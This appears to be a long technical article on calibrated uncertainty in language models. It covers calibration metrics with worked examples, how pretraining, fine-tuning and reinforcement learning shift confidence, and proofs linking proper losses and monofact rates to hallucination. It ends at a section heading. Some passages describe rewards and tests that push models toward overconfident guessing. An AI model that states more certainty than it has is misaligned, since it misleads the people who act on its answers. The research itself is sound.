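# Training-data curation and post-training methods for calibrated uncertainty in language models

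## What calibrated uncertainty is and where training can change it

People ask large language models about medicine, law, code and much else, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The idea comes from forecasting. Glenn Brier published a score for probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950, and researchers still use it on language models.

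Developers can work on calibration by choosing, filtering or rewriting the pretraining text. They can also train the model further after pretraining, or correct its confidence scores once all training is over.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

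where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Given 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The condition only makes sense for groups of answers, since any single answer is simply right or wrong.

Calibration is different from accuracy, and a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same pictures. The average confidence of a five-layer network of 1990s design was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

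Calibration also differs from *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that reports a confidence of 0.7 for every answer and gets 70% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

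### Three scores and 100 questions

The standard scores require only a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 45 of the first group and 24 of the second are right, overall accuracy is 69%. The model is calibrated at 0.6, where 60% of its answers are right, but overconfident at 0.9, where only 75% are right.

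*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

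The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. At 0.6, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.222. Lower is better, and a model can minimise its expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

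*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, the calibration part is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. The uncertainty part depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy lies from the overall 69%, and here it is 0.0054. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The total is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222, the same Brier score as before.

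The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

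where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, hence 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. That gives (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines the measure using a curve that plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. At a threshold of 0.9, 65% of this model's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones are above the threshold. The area under the curve is again 0.58.

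It helps to see what happens to the scores when the answers stay the same and only the confidence figures change:

| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 for the same 60, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for all 100 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.75 removes the calibration error and leaves discrimination unchanged. Giving every answer 0.69 also removes the calibration error, but it eliminates the little discrimination there was. ECE is the same after both changes, which is one reason to report it beside another score. Its value also depends on choices such as how confidences are binned.

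### Where to read a model's confidence

An image classifier puts out one probability per label. A language model writes sentences, and researchers read its confidence in three main places.

*Token-probability confidence* comes from the model's own arithmetic. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

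$$P(a \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product. On a multiple-choice question the probability of a single letter is enough.

When a language model answers in free text, it divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". *Sampled-answer confidence* accounts for this by asking the question many times and grouping the replies by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies to each question, reduced each to a short answer (with a second language model where the replies were not simple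 numbers), and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the coarseness of this measure with few samples as a reason to judge it by AUROC instead of ECE.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model expresses in its reply, such as "I am 80% sure". Hedges like "I think" express it less precisely. Most people who use a chatbot see only the text, so this is the confidence they act on.

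A model's measured confidence on a single question can vary widely with how researchers measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability. Token-probability confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, this change reversed whether token-probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Token-probability confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a claim that it is better or worse calibrated than stated confidence means little unless the prompt is specified.

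The gap also varies by language and model. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token-probability confidence. In English the two were about equal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better, so the models contain information about their correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. A training method can therefore improve one kind of confidence without changing another, and a claim that it "improves calibration" is incomplete unless it specifies which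 kind.

### What each stage of training can change

Developers typically train a language model in three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and some form of preference training or reinforcement learning (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). They can then correct the finished model's confidence.

*Pretraining* uses far more data than any other stage. The model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and the resulting model, called a *base model*, is often calibrated. By choosing the text, developers can change which facts the model learns, how confident it is in them, and which expressions of doubt it sees, but they cannot remove all uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero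 and von der Wense distinguish between uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, and uncertainty in the question itself, for example from ambiguous wording, which more data cannot reduce.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token training on example prompts and replies, which teach the model how to answer, including whether to express doubt. The penalty stays the same, but *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked twelve confidence measures across six models and three datasets and found large changes after SFT. Over ten passes through the fine-tuning data, one ranking score fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes. Because this score measures ranking, the result is more relevant to discrimination than to calibration as defined here.

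Preference training and reinforcement learning change the objective. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a judge model for the open OLMo 2 models graded candidate replies for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The top-scoring reply became the chosen one, and one of the others became the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to predict what people prefer and uses its predictions as a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking the final number in a mathematics problem.

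Pretraining and rewards for right answers can favor different probabilities on the same question. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question tells the cases apart. The model answers A with probability *q* and B otherwise. The pretraining penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.6. A reward of 1 for each right answer averages 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. Training on this reward pushes the model to answer A every time, so its token-probability and sampled-answer confidence rise to 1 even though it is right 60% of the time.

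Comparisons between training stages fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The number of wrong answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95 rose at every stage, including SFT. The paper's tables give inconsistent accuracy figures, so the direction of this change is more reliable than its size. Overconfidence is not inevitable in late training, because developers can also write a reward that scores the confidence itself.

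*Post-hoc correction* does not change the model's weights. A developer collects questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with its results, and fits a function (a *post-hoc calibrator*) that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence. In the example, the function would map 0.9 to 0.75. This corrects the average but cannot identify the 15 wrong answers among the 60, and any function that keeps the answers ranked in the same order by confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used for fitting come from the same distribution as the questions the model will be given later.

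### How much is settled early

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) come close to asking directly how much of a model's calibration is settled by its pretraining data and how much developers can add or repair later. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web pages, code and reference text, gave them all the same SFT, and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Then they checked whether the mixtures that produced more confident models before SFT still did so afterwards. The correlation averaged about 0.7 at the smaller size and about 0.4 at the larger.

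Fan and colleagues conclude that developers who want calibrated models should prioritize pretraining data over post-hoc correction. They also conclude that, as models grow, calibration from pretraining cannot be relied on to survive SFT, which is in tension with the first conclusion. Their figures support the second conclusion more strongly. However, the correlation concerns average confidence, and nine models could keep exactly the same order while all becoming overconfident. Both model sizes are also far smaller than those people use.

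Little other work addresses how selecting, mixing and filtering training data affects a model's confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to May 2025, lists this among the things researchers do not yet understand. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

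## Why next-token pretraining gives calibrated probabilities

The pretraining penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones, but no real model reaches that point. Base models get many questions wrong, yet their confidence is often accurate. The best current explanation is that training only has to remove the errors that are easy to remove for a model to be calibrated.

### When minimizing a loss produces calibration

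A *proper loss* is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when a predictor reports the true probability. The Brier score and −log *p* are both proper losses. Training a model on a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve. Half of the cases have label 0, with a measurement *x* spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have label 1, with *x* spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match those steps, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss, so training moves away from it.

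What does guarantee calibration is a kind of local optimality. Take a predictor $f$ and any function $\kappa$ that replaces each probability it gives with another. Błasiok and colleagues prove that $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such replacement lowers its expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

where $\ell$ is a (strictly) proper loss and $y$ is the true label. The proof is short. If $f$ is calibrated, the label is 1 in a share $v$ of the cases where it predicts $v$, and a proper loss is already lowest at $v$. If $f$ is not calibrated, replacing each prediction with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

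A predictor can satisfy this condition and still be far from the best possible one. Logistic regression fails the condition because it cannot represent the corrected curve, even though a function that would correct it exists. A deep network can usually represent such a correction with a few extra layers, so if it is still miscalibrated at the end of training, training failed to find an easy reduction in loss.

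### Grouping answers by meaning

To apply this argument to text, Nakkiran and colleagues write the grouping behind sampled-answer confidence as a *collapsing function* $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a reply $z$ and puts the reply into one of $K$ classes. The probability of a class is the total probability of the replies in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable class. The model's confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$, which the sampled-answer confidence method estimates from repeated replies. The model is right if the reference answer falls in class $k^*$, and it is calibrated under $B$ if its confidence meets the usual calibration condition.

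The theory allows any collapsing function, such as one that extracts the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A model can be calibrated under one function but not another.

Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. We can correct this by multiplying the probability of every reply in the top class by 9/14, or about 0.643, and rescaling so that the total is 1. The multiplication lowers the top class from 0.7 to 0.45 and leaves the rest at 0.3, and rescaling then gives 0.6 and 0.4. The loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top class is right, and falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 on the other 40%. On average, it falls by about 0.023 per question. The wording of the replies doesn't affect this result, because every reply in a class changes by the same factor.

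Nakkiran and colleagues generalize this into a family of corrections. Each one multiplies the replies in the top class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $c$ is the model's confidence and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated under $B$ if and only if no correction in this family lowers its expected loss. The main step is to look at how the loss starts to change as a small correction comes in. The rate of change is

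$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - \mathbf{1}\{\text{top class is right}\})\bigr],$$

which is zero for every $\tau$ only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. In the example, the rate among the questions at 0.7 is 0.1 × τ(0.7), so a negative τ lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error goes with a small possible reduction in loss.

### The proved and conjectured steps

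This equivalence holds for any model and any distribution of questions, but it doesn't show that real models are calibrated. To argue that they are, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model finishes pretraining with a loss that no easily learned correction could lower, reasoning that the model would already have learned any such correction during training.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. *Multicalibration* means calibration within every group of cases that a smaller network can pick out. If the smaller network has $k$ nodes and the predictor has the lowest squared loss of any network with $n$ nodes, then the predictor's multicalibration error is at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$ for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$. A larger error would mean that a few more nodes could reduce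 the loss by more than $\alpha$. The lowest achievable loss is between 0 and 1 and never rises with network size, so it can only drop by that much a limited number of times. However, the theorem covers only what networks can represent, and proving the conjecture would require a result about gradient descent, the procedure that trains real models.

The remaining step is to work out which corrections are easy to learn. A correction applies to whole replies, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished reply will fall in the top class, given the question and the tokens so far, including the candidate token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the corrected model multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

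$$1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescales. Take the correction from 70% to 60% again, and suppose that the top answer is Paris. If the reply begins with "Paris", *g* is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it begins with "Rome", *g* is 0 and the factor is 1. If it begins with "The", which gives nothing away, *g* is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability, "Rome" gains a third and "The" stays the same. The correction for replies that begin with "The" happens later, when the model gets to the name of the city.

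A model that can compute *g* therefore needs only a small additional calculation to correct its confidence. This too is a theorem about what a model can represent, and it doesn't establish whether training finds the calculation. The overall claim is a heuristic that a base model will be calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Before it starts writing, the model needs to be able to estimate how often it would say Paris, even if it can't identify the right answer.

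### The test on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions with open-ended answers: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics questions only, step-by-step reasoning.

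They calculated sampled-answer confidence from 50 replies per question and measured its calibration error with *smooth ECE*, which replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a moving average over nearby confidence values. They set the width of the moving average to 0.05, which makes the results roughly comparable to ECE with bins of that width.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. A small model gets more questions wrong, but it also spreads its replies over more answers. The results for three base models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern, along with the exception:

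| Base model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

The lack of any effect of size seems to contradict earlier work, but that work measured a different kind of confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that calibration improved with size. They measured the probability of a letter on multiple-choice questions, not the share of replies with the same meaning. Calibration also depended heavily on the format. It was better with examples in the prompt and much worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

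Kadavath and colleagues expected calibrated answers only when the prompt listed the options, because otherwise the model would split its probability among paraphrases of the same answer. Grouping answers by meaning removes that obstacle. The examples in the prompt may still affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues got all their results using prompts with five examples from the same question set, so their results are weaker evidence about a base model given only the question.

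In *BaseCal*, a separate team (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same thing using token probabilities. They tested base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 on free-form TriviaQA questions and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. In all three families, the base model was better calibrated than its post-trained versions. The theory covers only training on a proper loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning.

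### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. The same models were calibrated on the same question sets when they answered immediately, so the questions did not cause the underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning falls outside the theory because a model cannot predict its final answer before doing the working. To correct its confidence in that answer, the model must adjust token probabilities from the start of the reply, and the size of each adjustment depends on *g*, the chance of ending up at the most common answer. For "What is the capital of France?", *g* is easy to estimate in advance. For a long calculation, the model would first have to do much of the calculation, which is the extra computation that makes step-by-step reasoning useful.

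This explains why calibration is lost, but the underconfidence comes from how the test scores answers. Suppose that on nearly every question, 35 of the 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 15 make various mistakes. Confidence is 0.7, but the most common answer is right nearly every time. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead. A vote over many attempts is therefore more reliable than the size of the vote suggests, though any single attempt in this example is right only 70% of the time.

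### Predicting calibration without an answer key

The theory also suggests a way to predict whether a model will be calibrated without knowing any of the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tried it on GSM8K with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior cheaply. They sampled 50 replies to each training question from the base model and reduced each reply to its final answer. Then they trained the adapter to produce those answers directly from the question. For step-by-step replies, it had to guess where the reasoning would end up without doing any. They measured its success on 2,000 held-out questions by

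$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log P_{\text{adapter}}(B_x(z) \mid x)\bigr] - H(\pi_x)$$

The first term is the adapter's loss in predicting the base model's answers. The second is the entropy of those answers, averaged over questions. Because the answers vary from one sample to the next, no predictor can reach a lower loss than this. A gap of zero means the adapter has learned the base model's answer distribution exactly.

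They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. The base models were well calibrated where the gap was small. The gap and the calibration error were both large for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. The correlation is based on 15 points from one model family and one question set, and much of it reflects the contrast between direct and step-by-step answers. The smallest model is the more interesting case because the probe detected a calibration failure that had nothing to do with long reasoning.

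In earlier work similar to the probe, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained models to predict the share that would be right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks, where they were mostly too low. That method needs an answer key for training, but the newer probe doesn't because it predicts what the model will answer rather than whether the answer is right. For the same reason, it cannot detect when a model predictably gives the same wrong answer.

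### Rephrased questions and long passages

These results concern short answers to questions in a single wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can give quite different answer distributions for paraphrases of the same question. The paper proposes sampling answers across several paraphrases. It reports that this improves calibration, but it uses AUROC, which measures discrimination. A model can be calibrated over a large set of questions even if its confidence on each one would change with the wording. Its confidence then applies to its answer to that prompt, and is a less reliable guide to whether it knows the fact.

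Calibration is harder over long passages. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare the average of −log *p* over text the model generates (its entropy) with the average over text people wrote (its log loss). The two are equal if the model is calibrated. They gave base models with up to 72 billion parameters the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program, and had them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The models' errors accumulated because each odd token made the next one harder to predict.

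Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones on prose. On a log-log plot of error against model size, the slope was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with a slope of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues attribute the slow improvement to rare tokens. In their simplified model, a token that appeared only once in training throws the generation off course, and natural language has so many rare words that more data keeps introducing new ones.

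They also prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without raising the log loss if it could predict the entropy of the remaining text. This fits the account of step-by-step reasoning, because in both cases the correction depends on predicting what the model has yet to write. Good calibration on short answers is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on essays or reports.

### What this means for choosing pretraining data

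The argument depends on the loss and on test questions that resemble the training data, but it doesn't require high-quality data. Suppose 80% of the pretraining texts that answer a certain kind of question repeat a popular misconception. The loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.8. The model is then calibrated as a predictor of such texts, but on a test graded against the truth it is 80% confident in a wrong answer. Data that leaves a model ignorant is less of a problem, because the model's accuracy and confidence can both be low if it spreads its replies over many answers.

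Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory, but they did not test for it. Kadavath and colleagues tested calibration on TruthfulQA with lettered answer options and found that their large models were well calibrated. Showing the right answer among the options may make the task easier, so models may still be miscalibrated when they have to answer freely.

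Strictly, the theory applies only if the training data and the test questions come from the same distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is broad enough for models to behave as if this were true of ordinary question sets. By the same reasoning, a model can be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, as long as it can tell which kind of question it has. A developer who filters out a whole category of text could therefore leave the model less calibrated on that category, even if the remaining data is excellent.

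The amount of data also matters, because calibration depends on the loss on new text, not on the training text. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident. Developers trained them on small datasets until they fit the examples almost perfectly, so the training loss fell well below the loss on new images. Language models usually train on so much text, often seeing it only once, that the two losses stay close. Repeating a small, carefully chosen dataset many times could widen the gap again.

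These are inferences from the theory, since Nakkiran and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the pretraining data. Cao and colleagues found a hint that the data mixture matters. In their long-text experiments, error fell faster with model size in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than in the older Llama 2 and Pythia. They suspect the difference comes from changes in the pretraining data, especially a late stage of training on higher-quality, less varied text. They could not check this because the developers of three of the four model families have not published their training details.

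## How the frequency of facts in training data affects confidence

Web text mentions some facts thousands of times and others only once. In Cao and colleagues' simplified model, tokens that appeared once in training caused long passages to go wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a base model that closely matches the distribution of its training text has to produce some false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. How many it produces depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text.

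### The monofact bound

The result concerns *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rule that makes 17 smaller than 252,395. They consider a model that writes statements without any prompt, and prove that with high probability

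$$\text{false-statement rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{two small terms}$$

The *monofact rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training statements. It estimates how much the data leaves out. If we remove one statement at random, the remaining data lacks its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once, so the monofact rate is the chance that this happens. The next statement from the same source is about equally likely to contain a fact that the data lacks. The estimate comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

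If the monofact rate is 20%, about 20% of future true statements will be absent from the training data. A model that predicts text well therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, but the training data doesn't show which of them are true. For each true statement about what someone ate for lunch on Tuesday, there are thousands of false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

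A model can state fewer falsehoods by reserving less, but its distribution then departs from the true one. The miscalibration term measures this departure. Let $p$ be the true distribution over statements and $g$ the model's, and sort the statements into groups $B$ to which the model gives about the same probability. Then

$$\text{Mis}(g, p) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{B} \sum_{y \in B} \left| \frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y) \right|$$

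where $p(B)$ is the true probability of the whole group and $|B|$ is the number of statements in it. Suppose the model gives one probability to every statement it has seen and a lower one to every statement it hasn't, with totals of 85% and 15%. The true totals are 80% and 20%. Miscalibration is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05, so at least about 0.20 − 0.05 = 15% of the model's statements are false. In this example the actual rate is also about 15%, because almost everything the model has reserved for unseen statements falls on false ones.

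The two small terms allow for chance variation in the data. For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, one is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, and the other is about $7/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training statements. With a million training statements and a million false statements for each true one, the two terms together lower the 15% to a little over 14%.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be much higher in general. A procedure that memorizes the training data and gives unseen statements a total probability equal to the monofact rate is almost perfectly calibrated, and it generates falsehoods at no more than that rate. But a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has zero miscalibration by this formula and is almost always wrong.

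### Calibration over statements and calibration on questions

Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, does not capture this kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of a large group of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Its confidence in any date is 1/365, and it is right about once in 365 tries, so its ECE is about 0. Yet if it has to name a date, it is wrong 99.7% of the time.

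In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Measuring confidence by how often sampled answers agree would reveal the model's uncertainty here, but a person who asks once sees only a definite date.

A model can also avoid false statements by replying "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. If the training text rarely contains such replies, the model is badly miscalibrated in the bound's sense, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match their accuracy. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated, they mean that such models should depart from the distribution of the training text,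 which doesn't require a high ECE. They also point out that a model can be wrong every time and have no calibration error if it reports 0% confidence in each answer.

### A more general argument about pretraining

The 2024 bound covers only arbitrary facts and has no questions or "I don't know" replies in it. Kalai and colleagues' two later papers include both, and derive the bound from a more general result about errors. (The papers also argue that tests reward guessing, but the pretraining result doesn't depend on this.)

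They compare writing with a yes-or-no task, in which a model has to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task if we count its answer as "valid" when it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

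$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the yes-or-no task ("is it valid"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold.

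The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. When the model accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with probability greater than $1/|E|$. The same error appears on the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so it contributes at least twice as much to the model's error rate in generation as to its error rate on the test.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Suppose rejected valid statements make up 20% of the training distribution. If $\delta$ is 0, the model assigns 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this 20%, and the rest falls on errors. Valid statements are half of the yes-or-no test, so these rejections add 10 percentage points to its error rate, and doubling that gives 20% again.

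Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small, for much the same reason that it gives calibrated answers. Kalai and colleagues show that if $\delta$ isn't zero, multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some common factor and then rescaling would lower the loss. A small $\delta$ is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it involves only one threshold.

Applied to arbitrary facts, the argument gives a bound for questions. The training data consists of $N$ questions, each with either the right answer or "I don't know". The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability,

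$$\text{err} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays it is 364. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get about 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The 2024 bound is useless here at the same level of certainty, because one of its small terms would be 300/364, or 0.82.

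This result also shows why adding "I don't know" to the pretraining data doesn't solve the problem. A model that matches the data learns how often "I don't know" follows a question in the text, which doesn't teach it to give that response whenever it lacks the answer.

None of this makes false statements inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never states a falsehood. Such a program would predict ordinary text very poorly. Post-training can likewise reduce false statements by moving a model away from the distribution of ordinary text.

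### Which facts the bound applies to

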